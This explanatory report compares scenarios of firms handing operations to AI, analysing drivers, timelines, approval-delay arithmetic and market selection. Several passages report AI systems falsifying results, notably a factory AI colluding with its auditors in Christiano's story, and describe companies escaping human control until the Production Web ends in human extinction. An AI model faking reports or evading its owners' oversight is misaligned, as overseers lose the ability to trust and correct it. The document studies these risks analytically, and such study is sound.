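# What drives firms to hand their operations to AI, and how fast: the rival assumptions in scenarios of AI-run firms

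## What a handover to AI is, and what the scenarios say about its speed

A handover to AI is the transfer of a firm's work and decisions from people to AI systems. It can happen in stages, with employees first using AI as a tool, later giving it whole tasks, and perhaps eventually letting it manage. The last stage is the AI-run firm, in which AI makes the ordinary decisions, including management decisions, even if people still hold the company's legal offices. AI researchers and forecasters have written scenarios in which firms go through some or all of these stages. They disagree about what drives the handover, and their estimates of how long it takes range from less than a year to several decades.

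Forecasters disagree partly because they have to guess so many things. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, lists among them how fast AI improves, how fast it spreads through the economy, how well it can substitute for human labor, how well firms and workers adapt, and what the models cost. Two forecasters can therefore agree on how good AI will be in 2030 and still differ by decades on when firms will hand their operations to it.

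### Five stages in one purchasing department

A company that makes garden pumps might have ten people in its purchasing department, who buy the castings, seals, cable and cardboard its factory uses.

At the tool stage, a buyer notices that seals are running low, picks a supplier and asks an AI to draft the order. The buyer corrects the delivery date and sends it. A supervised agent monitors the stock, compares quotes, picks a supplier and prepares the order, and a buyer approves it before it goes out. An order that took the AI two minutes to prepare may then sit in the buyer's inbox until Monday. This is human latency, the time a process spends waiting for a person to read, decide or approve.

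An unsupervised agent places orders without a person reading them first. People still set its rules, such as which suppliers it can use, how much it can spend and how many weeks of stock to hold, and they review the totals at the end of each month. Under AI management, the AI sets those rules. It might drop a supplier or double the stock of copper cable before a price rise, and it divides the work between other AI agents and the remaining human buyers. In an AI-run firm, AI also manages production, sales, finance and hiring in this way. The directors still sign the annual accounts the AI has prepared, because company law requires a human signature. They have a nominal human role, which is a post that a person legally holds while AI makes the decisions.

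Some of these steps require much more of the firm than others. Moving from a supervised to an unsupervised agent may require no new software, since someone only has to switch off the approval step. AI management requires more, because good rules about suppliers and stock depend on things experienced buyers know but have never written down.

Firms need not go through the stages in order. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several versions of a story about a "production web" of automated companies. In one version, software replaces the managers first and directs the human staff; in another, it replaces the engineers first and the managers later. A pump company on the first path would have an AI setting purchasing policy while people still typed the orders. The stages therefore rank how much a firm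 has delegated, and one company can be at different stages in different departments.

The number of employees also doesn't determine whether a firm is AI-run. *Looking back from 2041*, an online essay written as a history of the automated corporation, describes the first corporations without human workers appearing in 2032. Their human boards do something close to management, so they are not AI-run by the definition used here. A few years later, many companies still employ people for jobs that suit people but have effectively no humans in management, so they are AI-run.

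### Cause, speed and starting date

Any scenario of AI-run firms contains answers to three separate questions: what makes a firm move to the next stage, how long the move takes, and what year it begins. Most scenarios give the answers together, which makes it easy to accept or reject them as a package.

The cause, or driver, is whatever makes firms move to the next stage in a given scenario. One candidate is competition. The pump company stops reviewing orders because a rival that has stopped now buys faster and more cheaply. Another is a capability threshold, a level of AI performance at which handing over a function becomes worthwhile. The company stops reviewing orders once the agent makes fewer mistakes than the buyers who check it, whatever its rivals are doing. The last is deliberate choice, in which executives or governments decide how far delegation should go and could have decided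 otherwise.

In practice these drivers act together. A rival gains from an AI buyer only if the AI can do the buying, and someone always has to make the decision. One way to test whether a driver mattered is to ask whether the date of the move would have changed without it. If the pump company would have dropped the review in the same month even without competitors, competition was not the driver.

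A brake is anything that delays a move that would otherwise be profitable, such as liability, law or organized opposition. If the agent orders the right bolts but a department keeps its reviewers because the company's insurer insists on them, the insurer's requirement is a brake. If the department keeps them because the agent still orders the wrong bolts, there is no brake, since the move would not yet be profitable. Brookings, another American think tank, uses the word more narrowly, for policies that gain time by putting guardrails on AI-driven automation.

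The clearest example of treating speed and starting date as separate questions is the work of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes an imaginary leading AI company month by month. In March 2027 the company has an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, only faster and more cheaply. Nine months later, in December, it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The group thought that progress might plausibly run up to five times slower or faster than the scenario shows for 2027, so that the year's progress could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. In November 2025 it added a note that 2027 had been its single most likely year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and that its median estimates were somewhat later.

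The forecast dates have kept moving since then. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing a July 2026 podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, give his median for the full automation of AI research and development as the end of 2028. A later start does not change the estimate of speed. If the superhuman coder has not appeared by the end of 2027, we will have learned something about when the transition starts but very little about how long it lasts.

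The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) has the reverse combination, with late superintelligence and a quick handover. Action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, yet Rodriguez and Cox report that only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37.

The speed of a handover also depends on whether we measure it in one firm or across an economy. Suppose every manufacturer takes two years to get from reviewed orders to AI management, but their starting dates are spread over twenty years. The change is abrupt for people working in any one firm, but the industry as a whole takes twenty-two years. The nine months in *AI 2027* refer to one laboratory, while the scenarios that span decades cover whole economies, so some of the difference between their timelines is not a disagreement.

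### The main scenarios side by side

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small steps, each of which makes sense to whoever takes it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy at the pace of earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity.

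| Scenario | Kind of text | Claimed driver | Claimed duration | Kind of firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production Web (Critch, 2021) | Illustration | Competitive pressure to produce | "A few years" to replace the workers at most of the companies; no starting date | Automated companies that trade mainly with one another |
| *Looking back from 2041* (online essay, 2024) | Illustration | Lower costs; slow adopters fail on price | About fifteen years, from the mid-to-late 2020s to 2041 | Ordinary companies with AI management and human boards |
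| *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, January 2025) | Argument about a risk | Market incentives, above all competitive pressure | None given | Firms in general, as they cede decisions to AI |
| *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025) | Forecast | AI crossing capability thresholds, during a race between laboratories and states | Nine months, March to December 2027 | One AI laboratory with a "corporation of AIs" inside it |
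| *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) | Forecast and recommendation | Adoption as firms learn to reorganize their work | Decades | Firms in which people increasingly supervise and control AI |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* (AI Futures Project, July 2026) | Recommendation | Deliberate choice by the American and Chinese governments | Most paid work gone by 2036–37; superintelligence in 2040 | Existing companies using AI under a shared ceiling on capability |

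*Gradual Disempowerment* does not say how many years its scenario would take. Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual" to mean that the process needs no acute jumps in capability, unlike the sudden AI takeover that dominates writing on AI risk. The word does not indicate how long the process would last. One chart models the share of tasks left to people as it falls to zero "in a fixed amount of time", but the caption does not specify how long that is. The only future dates in the paper come from a quoted 2024 post by Critch, who put a 40% chance on humanity ceding control to AI between 2030 and 2040 in a way that ends in extinction. His estimate is about humanity as a whole and does not cover how quickly firms would hand over their operations.

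A process without jumps can still be very quick. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues base their fast scenario on this kind of growth, starting from measurements by METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. For coding tasks, METR found that the time horizon doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. Because gradual change can be fast or slow, *Gradual Disempowerment* is compatible with a handover in three years or in forty, and is not evidence for either.

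A slow take-off can still include a fast handover. Critch classes the Production Web as a slow take-off, meaning that AI climbs gradually from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Yet in the story, most of the companies in the web replace all their workers within a few years. He also asks readers not to dwell on how fast the technology moves, because he is interested in a competitive process that reaches the same end whichever job AI takes over first.

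How much weight a date deserves depends on the kind of text it comes from. *AI 2027* is the most straightforward forecast of the six. Its stated goal is predictive accuracy, and it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. But the group behind it considered the account much better grounded through the end of 2026 than afterward, because from 2027 on the story depends on AI speeding up AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor present their thesis as a description of present AI, a prediction and a policy stance, so it can also turn out wrong.

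The Production Web and *Looking back from 2041* are illustrations. *Looking back from 2041* ends with remarks describing it as an exploration of one way things might go and expressly not a prediction, so it would not be refuted if 2032 passed without a single company free of human workers. Readers can test an illustration by checking whether each step would lead to the next, for instance whether firms that are slow to automate lose on price. Kulveit and colleagues' paper can be tested the same way, because its argument depends on its claims about incentives.

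*AI 2040: Plan A* presents what should happen, and puts the chance of anything like it at 5 to 20%. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of both AI Futures Project scenarios, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that the scenario stipulates that America makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as it plausibly would. The scenario therefore mixes hopes with predictions. In *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz reports the AI researcher Richard Ngo's complaint that it is hard to tell which parts are aims and which are there for realism. Ngo also doubts that AI would spread through the economy as fast as it does in the scenario. Mowshowitz considers this the strongest criticism and thinks the scenario is optimistic, but he also thinks slower growth would leave its recommendations much the same.

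It would matter a great deal for the speed of a handover. The figure of 8% in work by 2036–37 is what the authors expect if the two governments make their deal and keep it. The year 2040 is a policy target. Only 2030 is a forecast of what happens if governments leave the laboratories alone. It is the year in which the authors think superintelligence would have arrived without the deal, and the date when AI would run a pump company cannot be inferred from it.

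## Competitive pressure to remove human delay and cost

In several of these scenarios, firms hand over their operations because their rivals do. A firm that waits for people to approve its decisions becomes slower and more expensive than one that doesn't, and it has to stop waiting or lose its customers. The argument has four premises:

1. AI does the work faster or more cheaply than people.
2. Human review then becomes the slowest step.
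3. Firms that drop the review beat firms that keep it.
4. No firm or state can hold out alone.

Any of these can be false while the others are true. At the garden pump company, an AI may prepare orders in two minutes, but if the foundry takes six weeks to deliver the castings, a day's wait for approval is not the slowest step. If customers care mostly about how long a pump lasts, a rival won't attract them by ordering its seals a day sooner. And if a government requires every pump maker to review its orders, none can gain an advantage by skipping the review.

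### How faster AI makes approval more expensive

Suppose a process takes ten days: nine days of work and one day of waiting for a manager's approval. The table shows what happens as AI speeds up the work but not the approval. The last two columns show how many times the firm can complete the process in 30 days if it starts again as soon as it finishes.

| Speed of the work | Days of work | Total with approval | Time saved by dropping approval | Rounds in 30 days with approval | Rounds without |
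|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 9 | 10 | 10% | 3 | 3.3 |
| 2 times | 4.5 | 5.5 | 18% | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| 9 times | 1 | 2 | 50% | 15 | 30 |
| 30 times | 0.3 | 1.3 | 77% | 23 | 100 |

If human approval takes a tenth of the total time and AI makes the rest of the work *f* times faster, approval's share rises to *f*/(*f* + 9). The pressure to remove people therefore grows with AI's abilities, so competition and capability thresholds are not independent drivers. A pump maker facing the same rivals for ten years could keep the approval step while AI is twice as fast as its staff and drop it when AI is 30 times as fast.

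For some businesses, the percentages overstate the pressure. Dropping approval saves one day in every row, and a customer who needs a pump by April doesn't care whether the order took 1.3 days or 0.3. Speed matters more to a firm that repeats the process and learns from each round, for instance by testing prices or product designs. By dropping approval, such a firm gains about one extra round a month when AI doubles the speed of the work, and 77 when AI works 30 times as fast.

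A firm can also speed up the review. The request spends most of the manager's one-day delay waiting in an inbox. If someone on duty answered within an hour, the fastest version of the process would take a little over eight hours, and dropping the approval would save only 12%. But the firm would then have to pay people to be on duty, and each of them can check only a limited number of requests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) discusses this limit using the management term "span of control", which here means how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without getting too tired or missing too many errors.

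The cost of review follows the same arithmetic as the delay. If a buyer's time preparing an order costs $20 and a manager's time approving it costs $5, approval is a fifth of the total cost. If AI prepares the order for $1, approval still costs $5 but is now five sixths of the total. This matters even to firms that don't need extra speed, so the pump company would probably feel pressure to cut costs before it felt any pressure to deliver faster.

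Some firms may keep the approval step only as a formality. A manager who has to clear 400 orders by lunch will approve nearly all of them without reading them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, suggests that workers will face competition from human-AI teams before they compete with autonomous AI. If the people in those teams have largely stopped using their own judgment and the teams are still more efficient than their competitors, competition will have removed human control even though people still hold the jobs. Whether firms can tolerate the resulting mistakes depends on how reliable the AI is.

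### The Production Web

Critch tells three versions of the Production Web story. In the version where management is automated first, technology companies sell assistants that read a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff, and even settle conflicts, without them. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies close deals faster and begin to trade mainly with one another, in materials, construction, real estate and utilities. One of them then builds an engineering assistant, and software and robots take over the remaining jobs. These companies now find banks with human staff too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators lose the paper trail they relied on.

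When engineering is automated first, the companies start with coding assistants. Engineers automate most of their own work, and some firms use the assistants to write negotiation software. One of the companies later develops a management assistant, which decides what to build next and instructs the coding software.

The last version begins like the first, except that some banks automate and keep the companies as customers. Governments demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Then a few countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries have to follow or become less important. All three versions end in human extinction, because the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need and machines don't.

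Critch explains why the ending does not depend on who automates first by comparing the process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it makes little difference who walks in front. Competitive pressure keeps the companies in the story on course in a similar way, because it favors those that produce faster, whether they do so by replacing managers, engineers or bankers.

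Simple arithmetic about delays supports part of this argument. Each function a firm automates increases the share of time taken by the people who are left. If AI replaces the managers first, the engineers become the slowest step, and vice versa. If companies can negotiate a deal in an hour but the bank takes a day to move the money, they will want to get around the bank.

The order of automation could still matter, because people decide on each step. If firms automate engineers' jobs first, the remaining managers must choose whether to automate their own, and they have good reasons to delay. Competition has to be strong enough to overcome their reluctance, and Critch assumes that it is. A commenter on the post objected that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation, but expected that more work on the scenarios could address most of these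 factors. Until someone does that work, the three versions make it plausible that different routes lead to the same outcome, but they don't show that firms will reach it.

### Four incentives in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues give four incentives for firms to adopt AI and delegate authority to it, starting with competitive pressure. They expect AI to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use. Companies that kept strict human oversight would then be at a significant disadvantage and might become uncompetitive.

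They call another incentive "scalability asymmetries". A good buyer of castings needs years of experience, and the pump company can't copy her when it opens a second factory. It can copy an AI buyer for the price of the computing power, run it day and night, and update every copy at once. Firms that depend on AI can therefore grow faster, which gives investors a reason to fund them.

Governance gaps are differences in how the law treats people and AI. A firm that employs people has to follow rules on minimum wages and workplace safety, pay social security contributions and deal with income tax. Few equivalent rules or costs apply to an AI doing the same job. Even where a person and an AI work equally well and cost the same before tax, the firm saves money by choosing the AI.

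The remaining incentive, anticipatory disinvestment, starts before AI can do the job. If the pump company expects AI to handle purchasing in five years, it has little reason to train junior buyers now, and young people have little reason to learn the trade. Five years later the company has few people who could do the work or check it, so the expectation has increased its need for AI and helped bring about the handover.

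Of the four incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe, only competitive pressure depends directly on rivals. A monopolist would also like workers it can copy, and it would save the same payroll taxes. Scalability and governance gaps matter mostly because they make AI cheaper, and a legislature could close the governance gaps by taxing AI work or cutting taxes on human work. Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how strong any of the incentives is. Anticipatory disinvestment may matter most for the speed of a handover, since each year that a firm doesn't train anyone makes it harder to return to human staff.

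### Electronic trading and financial advice

Kulveit and colleagues name trading as one of the few areas where people have already delegated decisions to algorithms. Trading is a good test of the argument because the need for speed did push people out of executing trades.

In the 1990s, two exchanges competed for trading in German government bond futures, which are contracts to buy or sell the bonds later at an agreed price. Traders at LIFFE in London shouted their orders across a floor, while a computer matched orders at the Deutsche Terminbörse in Frankfurt. LIFFE had most of the trading at the start of 1997, but by the end of 1998 practically all of it had moved to Frankfurt, and LIFFE was replacing its floor with electronic trading.

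The four premises predict this, but exchanges are an unusual business. Traders want to be where other traders are, because they need someone to trade with. An exchange that starts losing business therefore tends to lose nearly all of it, whereas a pump maker doesn't lose its remaining customers just because some have left. Speed was also only one of Frankfurt's advantages, since it was cheaper and let traders abroad connect from their own offices.

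Trading firms stopped requiring human approval of each order because it was too slow. An algorithm can respond to a price within microseconds, while a person needs about a fifth of a second to respond to anything, and the price may be gone by then. People at these firms continued to choose strategies, set limits on losses and decide when to switch the algorithms off. In this report's terms, the firms adopted unsupervised agents but not AI management. For most of that time, no software could have done the managers' jobs well, so the example doesn't show whether firms would keep people in those jobs once AI is better at them.

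Stock trading shows that automatic checks can replace human approval. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the broker Knight Capital sent out millions of unwanted orders and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. American regulators already required brokers to run automatic checks on orders before they reach an exchange, and they later fined Knight for having inadequate ones. People set the limits, and the checks apply them at machine speed. Because the rule covers every broker, none can gain an advantage by leaving the checks out.

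Many buyers of financial advice pay for human judgment. Since about 2010, online services such as Betterment have managed people's savings automatically for around 0.25% of the money a year, while human advisers commonly charge about 1%. Human advisers have still kept a large business, though they would probably have lost most of their customers by now if people cared only about price and speed. In 2017 Betterment itself began to sell access to human advisers for a higher fee. Some clients want a person to explain things and talk them out of selling in a panic, so a firm that removes the person to save money is selling those clients a worse product.

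These services used fairly simple software, and clients may feel differently about an AI that can discuss a divorce or retirement with them. Either way, the pump company can't count on such loyalty, because customers don't choose a garden pump based on whether a person ordered its seals. Its purchasing department is therefore more like a trading desk than a financial adviser, though it doesn't need to act within microseconds.

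### Do the owners lose control?

A firm's owners can stop approving individual orders, or even let AI run the whole business, without giving up control. They can still collect the profits, replace the AI or sell the company. Competition doesn't require the AIs to own the money they earn. The AI researcher Tom Davidson makes a version of this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his response to Kulveit and colleagues, where he writes that he could compete by letting his AIs earn as much money as possible for him with no oversight at all.

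The owners' supervision may also slow the firm very little. The firm whose AI works 30 times as fast can complete 100 rounds a month, but only 23 if a manager approves every one. If the owners instead stop everything for one day a month to examine the results, it completes about 97. Competition therefore gives firms a strong reason to drop the manager's approvals but hardly any reason to drop the monthly inspection, so it could produce AI-run firms whose owners still decide what the firms are for.

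Inspection only helps owners if they can learn something from it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight would work, because AI labor may be too fast, too large and too complex for people to follow. Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes how this could happen. As factories and investments become harder to understand, people judge them by results, such as whether shareholders get paid. One factory colludes with its auditors to report an excellent quarter without the revenue to match. People respond by penalizing fraud more heavily and adding more sensors and auditors, but these are AI systems too. In the end, human chief executives mainly decide how to delegate, and they can talk about their companies only because AI assistants give them talking points. Christiano guesses that getting from a "kind of weird" world to the end of such a story would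 take 3 to 30 years.

The AI systems in Christiano's story are misaligned, meaning that they pursue something other than what people want from them. In this case, they pursue good reports more than what the reports are supposed to measure. Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either need this kind of misalignment or end with a small group of people in control. If he is right, competition can explain why firms automate, but not by itself why all owners would lose control.

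Boards might also give up their supervision without pressure from rivals. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, argues that directors' oversight will erode as machines get better at more tasks, including monitoring. On this account, a board stops checking once machines are capable enough that its checks no longer add anything, so even a monopolist's board would stop.

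Owners also have strong reasons to resist losing control. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal liability of AI agents, points out that the human owner of an AI-run corporation won't want to let the AI use the corporation's assets however it likes. Davidson adds that only a few people run the leading states and AI companies, and that truthful AI advisers would warn them before they lost power. He asks critics to weigh competitive pressure against these people's self-interest, and finds that Kulveit and colleagues aren't concrete enough to do so.

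In a reply to Davidson's post, Kulveit argues that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the name of His Majesty, who has very little say in how the government uses it. Another reader answers that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and Parliament overthrew James II. This seems right, so the monarchy is still a good example of a nominal human role but not of control that slips away unnoticed.

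One of Kulveit's co-authors offers two other replies in the same discussion. The first is that some owners may knowingly accept a bargain in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years, after which their AI acts without restriction. Each owner who accepts makes it harder for the rest to keep up. The second, which is the co-author's main worry, is that safer AI may perform so much worse that firms under competitive pressure won't use it even if it exists. The second reply is more persuasive because it doesn't require owners to be careless about their own future, but it depends on the size of the performance gap. Owners can accept a safer AI that reduces their output by 3%, as the monthly inspection does, but probably not one that reduces it by 77%.

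Much of the disagreement depends on that number, which people on both sides tend to assume. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a response to Kulveit and colleagues on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen expects a decentralized future with checks and balances and plenty of human ownership. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, answers that ownership won't help if every owner has to leave the AI in charge or lose to someone who does. He thinks Kulveit and colleagues should have stated this assumption explicitly. He doesn't estimate how much an owner would lose by keeping some control, and the monthly inspection suggests the loss could be very small.

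### Layoffs and market power

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), by the investment research firm CitriniResearch, imagines competitive pressure to adopt AI causing mass unemployment. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2%. In the scenario, clients begin to build their own software with AI, and software companies' shares fall by 40 to 60%. The companies most threatened by AI adopt it fastest, because they have no real alternative. They cut staff and spend part of the savings on AI. A typical firm's annual spending on employees falls from $100 million to $70 million while its spending on AI rises from $5 million to $20 million, which lowers its total costs by 14%. The people laid off spend less, so other firms sell less and make cuts of their own. These cuts are rational for each firm but together wreck the economy.

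CitriniResearch presents this as a scenario, not a prediction. In the scenario, buyers also abandon human real estate agents, because the agents' relationships with clients turn out to be "friction with a friendly face". The record of financial advisers so far is evidence against this.

The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days, arguing that replacing office workers on this scale would take vastly more computing power than is used now (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). It expects the extra demand to raise the price of computing, so companies would keep people wherever machines cost more. This objection to the premise that AI is cheaper applies to an economy in which everyone automates at once, and the price rise would do little to stop the first firms to automate. The objection also becomes weaker as suppliers build more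 data centers.

Shortly afterward, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, asked why firms that can all see such a collapse coming wouldn't stop. In their model, *N* identical firms each choose what share of their tasks to automate. Every automated task saves the firm an amount *s*, the difference between a worker's wage and the cost of AI. Each further task is harder to integrate than the last, at a rate *k*. Each displaced worker also spends less, which costs the industry *ℓ* in sales. But this loss is spread over all the firms, so the one that laid off the worker bears only *ℓ*/*N*. As long as the answer lies between zero and one, each firm automates a share of

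(*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*

of its tasks. If the firms could make a binding agreement to maximize their joint profits, they would automate only (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. A firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so seeing the collapse coming doesn't change it.

In one example, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that AI costs 30% of a wage, that workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and that 30% of displaced workers' income is replaced. The saving *s* is then 0.7 of a wage, and the lost sales *ℓ* are 0.35 of a wage. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as it would under the agreement. With two firms, each automates one and a half times as much. A monopolist bears all the lost sales, so it automates as much as the agreement would allow.

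This seems to support the objection that firms with market power can wait, but it depends on workers spending half their income on one industry, which makes sense only if that industry is a large part of the economy. A monopolist in a small industry, such as a country's only pump maker, has little reason to keep workers employed to protect its own sales. If workers spend 1% of their income on its products, the lost sales fall to 0.007 of a wage, and the monopolist automates 99% as much as firms with countless rivals.

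A monopolist can delay handing its operations to AI because its customers have nowhere else to go. It can keep slow approvals and a large purchasing department for years and still make a profit. It would make more profit without them, so it still has a reason to cut them even though its survival doesn't depend on it. Its executives and owners decide whether to do so. In competitive industries they have less choice, although how much less depends on how quickly customers leave and how long a losing firm can survive.

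### Can anyone hold out?

In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a voluntary agreement between firms to limit automation would fail, because each firm gains by breaking it. A tax on every automated task would work if the government set it equal to the sales other firms lose when that task is automated. A government may therefore be able to restrain all the firms in its country, even if no single firm can resist the pressure to automate.

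The argument holds only if governments face competitive pressure too. In the Production Web, they face it when the banks adapt, and stricter countries have to relax their rules. In Christiano's story, a country that shut down its automated industry alone would have to accept military irrelevance. Mowshowitz thinks that stopping firms from using AI would be far harder than stopping laboratories from developing it, because so many more people would have to cooperate. Davidson is more hopeful because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they will deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI could help them reach agreements.

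People may also fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that makes the process worse. In their scenario, he writes, society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although conflict is a normal response to changes on this scale. Kulveit and colleagues do consider attempts to protect human workers through the state, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion in favor of automation. Opposition might lose for this reason, but that doesn't justify leaving it out of the scenario.

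When opposition begins may matter as much as how strong it is. In the version of Critch's Production Web in which the banks adapt, people ask their governments to shut the companies down. By then most people get their goods from the automated companies, and the governments find that they can't shut them down without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. If people had asked while the companies were still a small part of the economy, a shutdown would have been much less disruptive, so the chance of resisting the handover depends partly on how fast it happens.

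## How fast markets replace human-run firms with AI-run ones

An industry can come to consist of AI-run firms in two ways. Existing firms can hand their work and decisions to AI, or new firms can start with AI in charge and take customers from the old ones, which shrink or close without changing how they work. Economists call the second process "selection".

Suppose the garden pump company has nine human-run rivals of the same size. If it converts, a tenth of the market passes to AI management at once, and no customer has to change supplier. But the company first has to reorganize departments that it built around people, which can be slow and expensive. A new pump maker has nothing to reorganize, but it also has no factory, no shelf space in garden centers and no record of pumps that lasted ten years. It has to raise money and win customers from the old firms one by one. It could buy an old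 pump maker to get the factory and the customers, but then it would have to reorganize that company.

Small young firms seem able to convert to AI quickly. In *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) followed 94,789 American startups founded before the release of ChatGPT. They estimate that a startup whose tasks were all exposed to generative AI would have cut its staff by 8% within two quarters of the release. Only 31% of the average startup's tasks were exposed, so the typical cut was closer to 2.5%. The more exposed startups also became more likely to have high sales and to raise venture capital. These firms had about 11 employees on average, and people still ran them, so we can't infer from these results how long a company with 5,000 employees would need to hand over its management.

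Selection can also push existing firms to convert. The pump company's board may ignore an AI-run rival with 0.1% of the market, but probably not one with 5% that is doubling every year. If the board responds by converting the company, new firms will have changed the industry while replacing very little of it.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose the combined sales of AI-run firms grow at a constant rate *a* and everyone else's at a rate *h*. After *t* years, AI-run firms' sales are e^(*at*) times what they were and the others' are e^(*ht*) times what they were. The ratio between them has therefore grown by a factor of e^(*st*), where *s* = *a* − *h*. If *x* is the AI-run firms' share of the market, this is the same as

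d*x*/d*t* = *s* *x*(1 − *x*).

Biologists use this equation, called the replicator equation, to describe how a fitter type spreads through a population. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives it for two types of trader, and *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (Dosi, Moschella and colleagues, 2015) gives a version for competing firms.

When AI-run firms have 0.1% of the market, the ratio of their share to that of human-run firms is 1 to 999. At 50% the ratio is 1 to 1, so it has to grow 999-fold to get there. The natural logarithm of 999 is 6.9, so this takes 6.9/*s* years.

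| *s* | Yearly growth of AI-run firms if the others stay the same size | From 0.1% to 1% | From 0.1% to 50% | From 50% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 12 years | 35 years | 11 years |
| 1 | 2.7-fold | 2.3 years | 7 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 | 20-fold | 9 months | 2.3 years | 9 months |

About a third of the wait passes before AI-run firms reach 1% of the market, so a tiny share is compatible with both a fast and a slow takeover. The starting share matters less than the growth rate, *s*. Starting at 0.01% instead of 0.1% would make the wait a third longer, while reducing *s* to a tenth of its value would make it ten times as long.

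The dispute over whether the transition takes years or decades is therefore partly about *s*. In Critch's Production Web, most of the companies replace their workers within a few years. For selection alone to do this in three years, starting from 0.1%, *s* would have to be 2.3. The fifteen years in *Looking back from 2041* would require about 0.46, and a transition of 35 years would require 0.2. So people can agree that AI-run firms will win and still disagree about whether those firms will outgrow their rivals by a fifth or tenfold each year. Firms in these scenarios also convert to being AI-run, so *s* could be lower than these figures.

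It is also unlikely that *s* would stay constant. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* models a market in which one type of trader's advantage shrinks as that type becomes more common. If the advantage reaches zero before the type has taken over, both types survive. The same could happen with pumps if AI-run makers first won the customers who care only about price and then had to win those who like dealing with a salesperson they know. If their advantage fell to zero at 40% of the market, their share would stop growing there.

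### How quickly firms open and close

In the formula, AI-run firms are a fixed group that only grows, but founders could keep adding new ones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026) counts 338,000 new American business establishments in the last quarter of 2025, compared with about 9.5 million in total. An establishment is usually a single workplace, so a chain's new branch counts too. The new establishments had about three employees each and together provided roughly 0.8% of private-sector jobs, or 3% over a year.

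If every new establishment from now on were AI-run, but grew and closed at the same rate as the rest, AI-run establishments would take about 23 years to reach half the economy, measured roughly by jobs. If they also outgrew the others with an *s* of 0.2, they would take about nine years, compared with 35 from faster growth alone, because the new establishments would shorten the early period when their share grows slowly.

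Founders are far from doing this. AI does seem to encourage them to start companies. In *Prompted to Start*, Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026) found that startup formation rose 20% in industries with high exposure to generative AI, relative to industries with low exposure. The new startups in exposed industries also had about 25% fewer employees. But their human founders use AI to do the work or sell products based on it, and they still hire people, so these startups are not the AI-run entrants assumed in the nine-year figure.

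Old firms can also take a long time to disappear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018) follows 569,419 establishments. A fifth of them closed within a year, but 18% were still open after 23 years. Those that survived the first year then closed at an average rate of about 7% a year, which would leave half of them open a decade later. Competition from AI-run firms could raise that rate, though for now new firms are the most likely to close.

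### How well markets reward better firms

Syverson (2010), in *What Determines Productivity?*, reports that very unproductive firms commonly operate alongside highly productive ones, which suggests that markets don't quickly move business to the most productive firms. He compared American factories in the same narrow industry. On average, the factory at the 90th percentile of productivity made 1.92 times as much as the one at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, other researchers found ratios of more than five to one. More productive firms were more likely to survive, but many unproductive ones survived too.

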